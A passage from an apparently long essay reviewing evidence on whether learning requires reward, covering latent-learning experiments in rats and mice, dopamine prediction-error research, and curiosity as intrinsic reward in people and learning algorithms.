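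John Seward's 1949 experiment is difficult to explain in either way. His rats explored a simple T-maze for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, after a last short exploration and a wait of about 25 minutes, Seward carried each rat to one of the two end boxes, where it found food. He then put the rat at the start. Most went to the side where they had been fed, while rats that had never explored the maze chose at chance. The food could not have strengthened a turn that led to it, because Seward had carried the rat there.

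Other evidence is harder to interpret. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats explored an empty maze. Experimenters always removed some rats from the place where food would later appear, and removed others from anywhere in the maze. The first group later learned faster. A Hullian would say that removal had rewarded these rats for reaching that place. The program shows the same advantage with the reward set to 0, because it visits the future goal more often. The researchers also helped it by making it replay its stay at the goal, to imitate a rat confined there. But the rats removed from anywhere also did better than rats that had not explored, and a reward for reaching the future food location can't explain that.

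By 1951 there were enough experiments for Donald Thistlethwaite to publish a review with 76 references, which sorted them into four designs. Croake uses the same four and lists the studies for and against latent learning:

| Design | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Rats run through a maze without food, then find food | 6 | 2 |
| Rats explore an empty maze freely, then find food | 9 | 2 |
| Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty pass food or water, then become hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
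| Hungry or thirsty rats pass something they don't need, then come to need it | 6 | 11 |

Croake concludes that latent learning is real and that the free-exploration experiments are the strongest evidence for it. Philip Jensen, writing in the 1950s, also found that the first two designs gave fairly consistent results and the last two contradictory ones. Croake's tally is a little generous, though. One of the nine free-exploration studies counted in favor of latent learning found a difference that was not statistically significant. Croake also explains away nearly every failure, for example by attributing two failed attempts to repeat Blodgett's result to the use of dry food instead of wet.

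In the failures in the last row, thirsty rats often ran past food repeatedly and then couldn't find it when they were later hungry. A learner that used only the state prediction error would have learned about the food as fast as about the water, just as it learned about the blank card. Real rats seem to notice less of what they don't currently need. Reward and need can therefore affect what an animal learns about, even if learning doesn't require them.

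Philip Jensen preferred a third explanation that involved neither a map nor a reward. He thought that a rat stuck in a blind alley gradually stops responding to the alley, as it would to any stimulus that goes on too long, and so comes to avoid it. In his experiments, exploration helped rats when the maze had blind alleys, but he found no benefit when he removed the alleys during exploration or when he used an open network of hexagons with no single correct path. Experiments with small groups of rats can easily miss a real benefit. If Jensen was right, Tolman was wrong about the map, but the rats still learned without reward.

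Textbooks tend to leave this argument out. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Robert Jensen, 2006) examined 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the common claims that the experiments prove "unequivocally" that reinforcement was unnecessary and that a mental map is the only explanation. That criticism seems fair on the 1930s evidence alone.

### The first way home

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues let each mouse move freely through a tunnel between its cage and a dark maze for seven hours at night, with no experimenter lifting it out. The maze branched six times to reach 64 dead ends. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water, a drop at a time, at one dead end. Ten others had water in their cages and got none in the maze. The researchers excluded one of these because it barely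 entered the maze.

The thirsty mice spent 47% of the night in the maze and the others 44%. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling gives mice "some intrinsic reward", meaning a reward signal that arises inside the animal without food or water. This version of the hidden-reward objection is the hardest to rule out, because exploring may itself be rewarding and experimenters can't study it without letting the mice explore.

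A reward for exploring might explain why the mice entered the maze, but it explains less well how they got out. On its first deep trip, nearly every mouse in both groups went to a dead end and then ran straight back to the entrance, making the right choice at six three-way junctions in a row. Often the way back shared only the central junction with the way in, so the mouse was not just retracing its steps. Even if reaching the cage was a reward, it came at the end of the run, so the mouse couldn't have learned the route it had just taken from it.

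Random choices at six three-way junctions would all be correct about once in 729 attempts. The true odds are better because the mice had consistent turning habits that tended to carry them forward and out of side branches. If those habits gave a 60% chance of the right choice at each junction, six in a row would still happen only about 5% of the time. Mice with and without water searched the maze with almost identical efficiency (0.385 and 0.384, where a perfect searcher scores 1 and a random walker 0.23), but this is weak evidence of learning because four simple turning habits account for about 87% of that efficiency.

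The thirsty mice learned the route to the water after about ten drops. At least five of the ten mice improved suddenly. One mouse found the water after 75 seconds in the maze, but its rate of long direct runs there from other parts of the maze didn't jump until 2,070 seconds, when it rose fivefold. This jump resembles the one in Blodgett's rats, but the mouse had already been drinking for half an hour, so reward may have contributed.

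In a later experiment from the same laboratory, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) fitted computational models to mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth and concluded that much of the learning happens before the first reward. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* also reports that mutant mice lacking both brain structures could still learn the routes, although they started learning later because they explored less efficiently. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learn the shortest route to a shelter while exploring, before they have experienced any threat.

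### Corridors of leaves and circles

In maze experiments, researchers measure learning only through behaviour. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) also looked for it in the brain in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*. They held a mouse's head still while it ran on a floating ball, surrounded by screens that showed one of two virtual corridors, each four metres long. The walls of each corridor had a different pattern cropped from a photograph, and the researchers call these patterns "leaf" and "circle". In the leaf corridor, a thirsty mouse could get water after a sound. After about two weeks, it licked in anticipation there but not in the circle corridor.

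A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods and heard the same sounds, but these mice were not thirsty and never got water. A third group ran past plain gratings. The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time across the visual cortex, and measured how well each neuron distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron that averages 1.3 in one corridor and 1.0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, has a d′ of 0.3, which was the threshold for counting a neuron as selective.

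Many more neurons became selective in the medial visual areas, towards the midline of the brain, both in the mice that had worked for water and in those that had only looked. The gratings produced no such change. The primary visual cortex changed little, and the lateral areas did not gain selective neurons for the two original patterns. Zhong and colleagues then added a second leaf pattern, which never came with water. The trained mice eventually stopped licking for it, and activity in their visual cortex came to differ more sharply between the two leaf patterns. The same difference developed in the mice that had only looked, which had never received water with either pattern.

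Reward seemed necessary only in the anterior areas. In the trained mice, a group of neurons there became active in the leaf corridor, several seconds before the first lick, and stopped firing when the water came. For the second leaf pattern, they were more active on trials when the mouse licked. This activity looks like a prediction of reward, and the exposed mice had nothing similar.

To test whether exposure helped later learning, the researchers trained 23 more mice for five days. Eleven had first spent ten days running through the same corridors without reward, seven had run past gratings, and five had done neither. On the first day of training, water came automatically in one corridor. On the second, the mice had to lick for it, and only those that had already seen the corridors distinguished between them. One of these mice first licked in both corridors, then stopped licking in the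 wrong one after about ten trials. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so the advantage lasted a few days at most. Zhong and colleagues compare this advantage to the way artificial neural networks learn a task faster after unsupervised pretraining (language models, for example, first learn to predict text).

In *Distinct streams for supervised and unsupervised learning in the visual cortex*, Zhong jokes that the exposed mice "just ran for FUN". If running was fun, it was presumably also fun for the mice that ran past gratings, but they gained no advantage. Running was also not rewarded more in one corridor than in the other, so a reward for running could not have taught the mice to tell the corridors apart.

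Reward does seem to change how the brain arranges what it has learned. *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex* (2026) reanalysed the recordings from three rewarded and three exposed mice, and reduced the activity of thousands of neurons to a few shared patterns. After training, describing this activity took an average of 3 patterns in the rewarded mice and 4.17 in the exposed mice. The patterns that best distinguished leaf from circle accounted for most of the activity in the rewarded mice but were minor in the exposed mice. So exposure may be enough for the cortex to separate the two corridors, while reward makes the separation prominent. But three mice per group is very few, and the rewarded mice were also thirsty and may have been preparing to lick.

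These results make it hard to maintain that all learning needs a reward signal. The cortex might still change only when some general signal of interest or arousal is present, and dopamine might be part of that signal. But if the signal were the same in both corridors, it would only permit learning. A reward signal for choosing between the corridors would have to be stronger for one than for the other.

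It is still unclear whether learning what to do requires a reward signal. Blodgett's rats kept entering blind alleys until they found food, and the mouse that had spent ten days among the patterns still licked in both corridors at first. It could probably tell them apart by then, but it needed the water to learn which corridor to lick in. Rosenberg's mice are harder to interpret, because they took the right way home before they had been rewarded for it. They may have been following a goal, or a reward signal may already have made home attractive, and their route through the maze would look the same either way.

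## Learning without dopamine, and dopamine signals that carry no value

Researchers can test more directly whether learning needs a reward signal by finding that signal in the brain and removing it. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists' main candidate for the signal has been dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release into the striatum and other regions.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), most dopamine neurons in monkeys fired faster after an unexpected reward, did not change their firing after a fully expected one, and fired more slowly when an expected reward failed to come. The reward prediction error δ followed the same pattern in the example of the sound and the food. The neurons also began to respond to cues that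 predicted reward, as the temporal-difference rule requires. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way.

Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning, using an effect called blocking that Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because it already expects the food. But when researchers artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the added cue. This is good evidence that a burst of dopamine is enough for learning, but it doesn't show that learning needs one.

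### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, tested mice genetically unable to make dopamine. These mice are very inactive, which makes their learning hard to measure. A mouse that stays at the start of a maze may not know where the food is, or it may know but not move toward it.

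The researchers dealt with this using two drugs. L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, restored what the mice lacked. Caffeine also made the mutants active, but without supplying dopamine. In the first experiment, mutant mice on L-dopa did about as well as normal mice in a T-shaped maze with a food reward. In the second, the researchers gave different groups of mutants caffeine, L-dopa or saline.

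On a later day, the caffeine-trained mice received L-dopa to restore their dopamine, and they knew where the food was. If learning required dopamine, they should have chosen at random. The result instead fits the view that dopamine only supplies the drive to go and get the food, so restoring it revealed what the mice had already learned. According to the review *Dopamine in the Brain*, they had learned normally with no dopamine in their brains during training. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

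Blodgett's rats showed the same gap between learning and performance, though they lacked food rather than dopamine. Food was present throughout this experiment, so it is not a case of learning without reward. Some other chemical may have carried a reward signal, or the mice may have learned where the food was from state prediction errors alone.

A later study of the same kind of mouse, *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, suggests a limit to what mice can learn without dopamine. Caffeinated mice without dopamine did not come to prefer a lever that delivered food, but they did if they received L-dopa or if the researchers used a virus to restore dopamine to the dorsal striatum alone. So without dopamine, a mouse may be able to learn where food is but not which action produces it. But choosing the lever also requires some desire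 for the food, and a mouse without that desire might look the same as one that had learned nothing.

### Liking, wanting and learning

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Kent Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s he believed, like most psychologists and neuroscientists, that dopamine produced pleasure. Experiments on rats changed his mind. He and his colleagues now divide reward into three parts: "liking", the pleasurable impact of a reward; "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on an animal; and learning, the associations and predictions the animal forms.

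Some of the evidence on liking comes from rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine. They still made the usual licking movements for sugar and reacted as usual to bitter quinine, and a drug that increases liking still worked on them. Their learning seemed intact too, since their reactions to a taste changed normally when it came to predict something different.

*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with only a tenth of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine away, and 70% more dopamine than usual in the gaps between neurons. They pursued a sweet reward more keenly than normal mice but showed no more sign of liking it.

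Therefore, neither losing dopamine nor having too much of it changed liking. This makes the popular description of dopamine as a pleasure chemical hard to defend. It also means that even if every kind of learning depended on dopamine, that would not show that learning depends on pleasure.

Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that short bursts of dopamine directly drive an animal's responses as well as helping it learn. If a rat runs to the food cup while an experimenter is stimulating its dopamine neurons, it may want the food more without having learned anything. A convincing test of learning therefore has to change dopamine at one time and measure behaviour at another.

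### Learning that one neutral thing follows another

Sensory preconditioning allows such a test. *Prediction Error*, a commentary from 2016, explains the procedure with a clicker and a tone. A rat first hears the clicker followed by the tone, with no reward. Later it hears the tone followed by food. Finally it hears the clicker alone and goes to the food cup, although the clicker was never paired with food. The rat must have linked the clicker to the tone when neither had any value, which makes this a simple form of latent learning.

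In 2017, Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse combined this procedure with blocking. Rats first learned that a neutral cue, A, came before another neutral cue, X. The researchers then presented A together with a new cue, either C or D, and followed the pair with X again. Since A already predicted X, ordinary rats learned little about C or D. In 18 rats, however, the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons, just as X began on trials with C and two or three minutes after X ended on trials with D.

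After that, all the rats learned that X came before sugar pellets. In the final test, with no stimulation, the 18 rats searched the food cup more often during C than during D. Nineteen control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, searched equally little during both. The burst had apparently restored the link between C and X.

C seems to have made the rats expect those particular pellets, by way of X. To check whether the dopamine had just made C attractive, the researchers made five of the rats ill straight after they ate the pellets, and another five ill about six hours before they ate them. The rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness searched less during C. If C had simply acquired a high value of its own, losing their appetite for the pellets should have made no difference.

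A second experiment tested whether rats normally need dopamine to link two neutral cues. The researchers silenced dopamine neurons in 17 rats for two and a half seconds as one cue ended and the next began. These rats later searched less during the affected cue than during a comparison cue, while 24 control rats showed no difference. The key statistical result in both experiments was fairly weak (p = 0.049 and p = 0.037).

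Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), working in a separate laboratory, found something similar in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*. They gave rats drugs that block dopamine receptors before pairing two neutral cues, then paired one cue with a mild electric shock and measured fear of the other. Rats that had received a blocker showed weaker learning. The experiment used no food or other reward, so what the rats learned is hard to describe as learning about reward.

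Drugs and silencing cannot show, however, whether dopamine guided what the brain learned or only permitted learning, as general arousal might. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues therefore measured dopamine release while rats learned that cue A came before cue B, and C before D (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, 2025). At first every cue produced a burst of dopamine. The bursts shrank with repetition, but those for B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further than those for A and C.

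Costa and colleagues then reversed the order within each pair in five rats, so that B and D came first, and the response to B and D returned at once. In six others they swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. The response rose again, even though each cue was as familiar as before and still came second. A signal for arousal or simple novelty probably would not depend on which familiar sound followed which. Two of these groups are very small, but all the groups showed the basic pattern. The same recording sites later produced ordinary reward prediction errors when food arrived.

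Costa and colleagues argue that the responses to A and C were not due to new information being rewarding in itself, an idea that also appears in theories of curiosity. If the cues had been valuable in themselves, the responses should have grown during training, as the response to a cue for food does, but they fell. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017) addresses the related objection that the clicker acquires value from the food that follows the tone. If it did, rats should work to hear the clicker, but they do not.

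*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports a cleverer test of whether artificial dopamine bursts add value or strengthen the link between two neutral cues. Rats learn such a link best from a moderate number of pairings. After 48 pairings instead of the usual 12, they search for food less in the final test. Many extra bursts should therefore make rats search more if the bursts add value, but less if they strengthen the link. The rats given extra bursts searched less, as they do after too many pairings.

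### Repeating an action because one has done it before

The rats with the neutral cues were learning about the world. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that helps mice learn what to do. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, which indicated whether to go left or right for water. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part, which had seemed to receive little information about reward.

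They propose that this dopamine reports an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it was predicted. In its simplest form the error is

δ = 1 − P(a | s)

where P(a | s) is the predicted probability of action a after sound s. This has the same form as the state prediction error, with the animal's own action in place of the next event. Suppose a mouse goes left after high tones half the time. When it next goes left, the error is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction rises to 0.55. It rises by the same amount whether or not the mouse finds water.

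The recordings fitted this description. Dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and rose less as the task became familiar. The response was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response again. Giving the mouse more or less water than it expected did not significantly change dopamine at the recording site, although it did in the ventral striatum.

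Greenstreet and colleagues also stimulated this dopamine as mice made their choices. The stimulation did not push the mice to one side on the trial itself, but over a session they came to favour the side that the researchers had reinforced. In a separate test, the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation. It changed what they did without seeming to be pleasant or unpleasant. (Other laboratories have found that dopamine in this region responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses too. How the two signals fit together is unknown.)

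This is close to Thorndike's law of exercise, in which repetition strengthens a connection even without satisfaction. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, gives a human example in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025). A new customer at a sandwich shop compares the options, but a regular picks the usual one by default.

In the researchers' computer model, however, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it began by choosing left and right equally often and nothing made it change. A learner with only reward prediction errors did master it, and a learner with both was faster. Mice seem to learn in the same way. Those without a working tail of the striatum began learning normally but fell behind once other mice were choosing correctly on about two-thirds of trials.

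So at least part of learning what to do needs no reward signal. But these mice first needed reward to learn which action was worth repeating. A creature that started with good habits, or copied them from a parent, might be able to skip that stage.

### Dopamine when nothing is happening

Dopamine also rises and falls when there is no reward and no task. When a mouse gets an unexpected drink, its dopamine rises while another brain chemical, acetylcholine, falls, and researchers think this combination makes it easier for connections between neurons to change. Anne Krok and colleagues at NYU Langone found the same combination about twice a second in mice that could run or rest on a wheel. It occurred before any drink arrived, whether the mice were running or still.

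Krok concludes that rewards "take advantage of a mechanism that is already in place". That may be right, but the experiment measured chemicals, not learning. It shows that conditions that seem to favour learning recur constantly without reward, but not that the mice learned anything during those cycles, or what would determine what they learned.

### What dopamine signals

Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, review the studies in rats and people. They argue that researchers have thoroughly tested how well dopamine fits the reward prediction error, but have seldom tested the assumption that dopamine plays no part in learning about anything else. They conclude that brief dopamine signals carry much more than a single sum of value. Schoenbaum's laboratory produced many of the experiments behind this conclusion,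 so the independent result from Roughley and colleagues matters more than its size suggests.

Gershman, Assad and colleagues, who defend the standard account, accept in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024) that its original form is probably too simple. But many apparent exceptions require only small changes to the account. In 2013, for example, researchers found that dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though there should be no prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the standard rule can produce such a climb if value rises steeply enough near the goal. Other theorists keep the rule but propose that different dopamine neurons track different kinds of reward.

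Defenders of the reward prediction error account also have new evidence. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) studied mice in a task where a cue became a less reliable guide to reward. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), argues that the dopamine responses matched reward prediction errors once the mice's beliefs about the task were taken into account. An animal's calculation may therefore look wrong to an experimenter but be correct given how the animal understands the task.

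*Prediction Error* offers a defence against the evidence from sensory preconditioning. When the rat learns that the tone precedes food, the tone may remind it of the clicker, and ordinary reward learning could then attach value to both. Or the rat may replay the two sequences later, while resting. Either idea could explain why dopamine neurons respond to the clicker in the final test, but it is harder to explain this way why silencing dopamine matters before any food has appeared, or why dopamine tracks which neutral sound follows which.

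In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose a third position, that dopamine sets how much an animal learns from an experience while another signal determines what to change. In the temporal-difference rule, dopamine would then be closer to the learning rate, α, than to the prediction error, δ. They followed nine thirsty mice as they learned to collect sweetened water promptly. Differences in the mice's early dopamine responses predicted how their behaviour developed, but not how a value signal for the cue developed. In a computer model of the task, the simulated mice also did better when dopamine set the learning rate than when it served as the error.

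These positions may each be right about different neurons. The reward prediction error is most evident in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, and the action prediction error in the tail of the striatum. But Costa and colleagues found prediction errors about neutral cues in the nucleus accumbens, so the standard account cannot be defended just by attributing the signals that don't fit it to another region.

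### Learning without the reward system, or a misnamed system

One interpretation of these findings is that learning can occur without the reward system. The best evidence for this is the mice that learned the maze on caffeine and the rats that learned about tastes after losing nearly all their dopamine. The other interpretation is that the "reward system" was misnamed. On this view, it signals many kinds of surprise, and researchers noticed surprise about reward first because they were giving juice to thirsty monkeys.

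The two readings are hard to reconcile. If dopamine is a general teaching signal, mice without any should have learned poorly, but Robinson's mice did not. The brain may have several such signals, and a mouse that has never made its own dopamine may have come to rely on the others. Silencing neurons for a few seconds in an otherwise normal rat is therefore probably better evidence of what dopamine usually does, while the mutant mice are better evidence of what a brain can do without it.

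The second reading seems closer to the truth for ordinary brains, although "misnamed" is too strong. Errors in predicting reward are still the best-replicated dopamine signal, and researchers have studied dopamine signals for neutral cues in far fewer animals. But both readings count against the claim that all learning needs a reward signal. The first allows learning without dopamine, the supposed source of that signal, and the second allows dopamine to teach an animal about things that have no value to it.

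The second reading is another reason to be cautious about brain scans. If a scientist's dopamine regions became active while she worked on a problem, that might mean only that something had surprised her.

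## Curiosity as a possible reward for finding things out

Someone who thinks learning requires reward can accept all the evidence about rats, mice and dopamine and still have a good explanation for the story of the flooded cellar. They can say that the woman was curious, and that finding things out is itself rewarding. Learning where a pipe ran was a small reward and finding the cracked joint was a large one, so she needed no pay or praise. If so, people who investigate with nothing else to gain are still learning from reward, and perhaps working for a pleasure they expect.

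### Doubt, gaps and the feeling of explanation

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an early version of this answer in "The Fixation of Belief" (1877). He described doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that they are content to keep. He called the struggle inquiry, and compared doubt to the irritation of a nerve, which sets off a reflex. On this account, people investigate to relieve a discomfort they already feel, and need not expect enjoyment. A psychological hedonist could welcome this, since hedonism counts relief from discomfort as a motive too.

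Peirce also saw that people who only want to stop doubting can pick any answer, repeat it to themselves and avoid everyone who disagrees. He thought this usually fails because people keep meeting others who believe something else. The woman could have blamed her neighbour's gutter and felt better until the next flood. But a false answer to a question with no practical use may never cause trouble, so relief alone doesn't explain why people who study such questions still reject easy answers.

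In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and that this gap feels like a deprivation. Someone who knows 3 of the 50 American state capitals will probably focus on the three she knows, while someone who knows 47 will notice the three she is missing. This explains why curiosity often grows with knowledge, but it makes it puzzling that people buy detective novels in order to have such a gap. Perhaps readers accept the discomfort because they enjoy relieving it.

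The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed a biological purpose for that pleasure in "Explanation as Orgasm" (1998). She described a restless "hmm" before an explanation and a satisfying "aha" when it comes, and argued that the "aha" is to building theories what orgasm is to having children. People may feel that they theorise for the sake of the "aha", but in her view the feeling evolved because it led their ancestors to work out how things cause one another. A false explanation may satisfy as well as a true one, just as sex can give pleasure without conception. If Gopnik is right, people who cannot feel the "aha" should inquire less. Peirce's account doesn't imply this, because doubt could still irritate someone who had never enjoyed an answer.

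### Paying for answers

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, looked for the reward in the brain. As Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) describe the experiment in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, volunteers in a scanner read trivia questions, rated their curiosity and confidence about each one, and saw the answer after a short delay. During the delay, activity in part of the caudate nucleus, which belongs to the striatum, was higher the more curious they were. In a follow-up, Kang and colleagues found that people waited longer, or gave up more of a limited supply of tokens, for answers they were more curious about.

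Spending tokens on an answer shows that people value it, but people also pay to have an itch treated, so the spending is as consistent with seeking relief as with expecting pleasure. The brain scans don't distinguish between the two either. Nautilus' *Why Curiosity Can Be Both Painful and Pleasurable* notes that the nucleus accumbens, one of the regions most reliably active when people anticipate a reward, was not active in this experiment. And in the experiments where people chose the product they liked least, activity in reward regions depended on the goal of the choice.

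Monkeys will also give up some reward for information. In experiments that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, each trial gave a monkey an even chance of a large or a small reward. Before the reward arrived, the monkey chose between a target that would reveal its size and one that would show a meaningless pattern. The choice had no effect on the reward, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative target, and in a later study they gave up a little juice for it. Dopamine neurons fired slightly more when the monkeys expected to see an informative cue. This is better evidence of a reward signal than the trivia experiment, because the preference developed with experience. But the information was always about juice, so the monkeys may have chosen it because they liked looking forward to a large drink.

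In 2020, Lau and colleagues tested whether people would risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity. Volunteers watched magic tricks that made them curious about how the tricks worked, or looked at pictures of food. They could then accept a gamble that might win them the secret or the food, but might instead give them a shock. People took this risk even for secrets that were of no use to them. *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* (Murayama, 2022) reports that curiosity and hunger activated a shared part of the striatum, and that this activity predicted whether people would act to satisfy them. This is strong evidence of wanting but weaker evidence of expected pleasure, since Sidgwick held that hunger itself is an impulse to eat and not a desire for the enjoyment of eating.

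Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) offered people things they had reason to expect would be unpleasant. They left students waiting in a room with prank pens, some of which gave a shock when clicked. Some students could tell from coloured stickers which pens would shock them, while the others knew only that each pen might. On average, students clicked about five pens when they didn't know what would happen and about three when they did. In another experiment, people pressed buttons that played either running water or fingernails on a blackboard. They pressed more buttons when the labels hid which sound would follow, and felt worse as a result.

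People don't click a prank pen because they enjoy shocks, and boredom can't explain the difference between the groups, since both waited in the same way. The students might have expected relief from not knowing. But people who felt worse after pressing more buttons got little relief overall, so the results look most like the "wanting" without "liking" that drugs and mutations produce in rats and mice.

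Relief from uncertainty also doesn't easily explain the results of an experiment by Hsiung and colleagues (2023), in which people watched line drawings take shape and tried to guess what they showed. People could end their uncertainty at once by asking for the answer, but the more curious they were, the more they tended to keep watching. Their curiosity felt pleasant at some moments and unpleasant at others. Murayama similarly distinguishes people who tend to enjoy the prospect of learning something from those who mainly feel deprived until they know it. So curiosity probably has no single feeling, and an experiment that measures only what people will give up for an answer cannot show which feeling motivated them.

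### Rewards for surprise and rewards for progress

Computer scientists have turned the idea into formulas for intrinsic reward, which a learner computes for itself. Suppose a program tries to predict what it will observe next, and e is the size of its latest error. The simplest rule is

reward = e

A program with this rule seeks out whatever surprises it. Oudeyer and colleagues favour a rule that rewards learning progress:

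reward = (average error a while ago) − (average error recently)

This program looks for places where its predictions are improving. Either number can replace the reward r in the temporal-difference rule, and the program will then learn which actions lead to surprise or to progress.

The two rules give different results when part of the world is random. A program could spend each session either on a toy keyboard, whose sounds it can learn to predict, or on a screen of random static. Each session on the keyboard halves its error there. Its average error on the static stays at 0.5 because there is no pattern to learn.

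| Session with that object | Keyboard: error | Keyboard: progress | Static: error | Static: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A program rewarded for error tries each object once, then returns to the keyboard, where its error was highest, at 0.8. This time its error there is only 0.4, so it switches to the static, where its error is always 0.5. Because that never drops, the program stays with the static and leaves the keyboard half learned.

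A program rewarded for progress needs two sessions with each object before it can compare them. The keyboard has then given it 0.4 and the static nothing, so it returns to the keyboard and earns 0.2 and then 0.1. Once the keyboard has little left to teach, that reward fades too. If the program sometimes tries things at random, it will move on to something new. (Real static would make the measured error bounce around 0.5, so a program that averaged too few guesses could mistake luck for progress.)

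Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that infants may work similarly. A baby can already predict that the walls won't move and can never learn to predict the colour of the next car, but it can learn how its hand will move. In one experiment they describe, a four-legged robot rewarded for progress lay on a play mat with a toy elephant it could bite, a hanging toy it could hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. It typically began with random movements, then tried many actions on the objects, and finally settled on the actions that suited each one. Nobody had programmed these stages, and their order sometimes varied.

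Barto's distinction between learning from surprise and being motivated by it applies here. Reward determines what these programs look at, but they learn what the keyboard sounds like from prediction errors. The formulas therefore support the claim that learning what to do needs a reward signal, but they don't change the evidence from the mice in virtual corridors on whether all learning needs one.

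Learning progress also fits long investigations badly. Someone who has been stuck on a problem for a year has made no better predictions about it, and the rule says she should have left for something easier. One reply is that ruling out a wrong idea is progress too. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, use a measure called information gain that can take account of this:

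information gain = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

If the woman in the cellar has four equally likely explanations for the flood, her uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Ruling one out leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so she has gained about 0.42 bits of information without finding the leak. Her second weekend fits this description, but a year in which someone ruled out nothing would not.

Matusch and colleagues compared several such measures across 26 pairings of an artificial agent with a game, using three Atari games and Minecraft. They checked how many of the scenes each agent reached had also been reached by human players. This overlap correlated at 0.79 with information gain and at 0.89 with the variety of what the agent saw, but only at 0.67 with the game's own score. People playing a game apparently do more than pursue points. But the researchers computed the measures afterwards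 from recordings, and some of the agents had been pursuing only the score. Both agents and people can gain a lot of information without being rewarded for it.

### Why one answer leads to another question

Murayama offers a fuller theory of what sustains curiosity. In his account, people notice a gap in their knowledge, estimate how rewarding the missing information would be, and look for it if the estimate is high enough. Finding it is rewarding, which makes them more likely to look again. This part of the process is ordinary reinforcement, with information in place of food. But unlike a meal, which ends hunger for a while, an answer often raises new questions. It can also make the subject seem more important and the next answer easier to understand.

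He illustrates the first of these effects with a simple model. A subject contains N facts, and any two of them are connected with probability α. A gap is a connection between a fact you know and one you don't. Learning the kth fact opens α(N − k) gaps on average and closes α(k − 1), so someone who knows K facts has

gaps = αK(N − K)

With 20 facts and α = 0.3, a person who knows one fact has 5.7 gaps, a person who knows ten has 30, and a person who knows nineteen has 5.7 again. In a subject as large as physics, nobody gets near knowing half the facts, so learning more keeps adding gaps. Trivia questions are a poor guide to why anyone studies physics for forty years, because each one amounts to a subject with very few facts.

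In an experiment by Fastrich and Murayama, students read up to ten facts, one at a time, about countries they knew little about, such as Burkina Faso, and could stop whenever they liked. Students who began with high interest in a country became more interested as they read and tended to finish. Those who began with low interest gained little and stopped early. This fits the theory, but the researchers grouped the results by when students stopped, and people whose interest happens to be rising will naturally keep reading.

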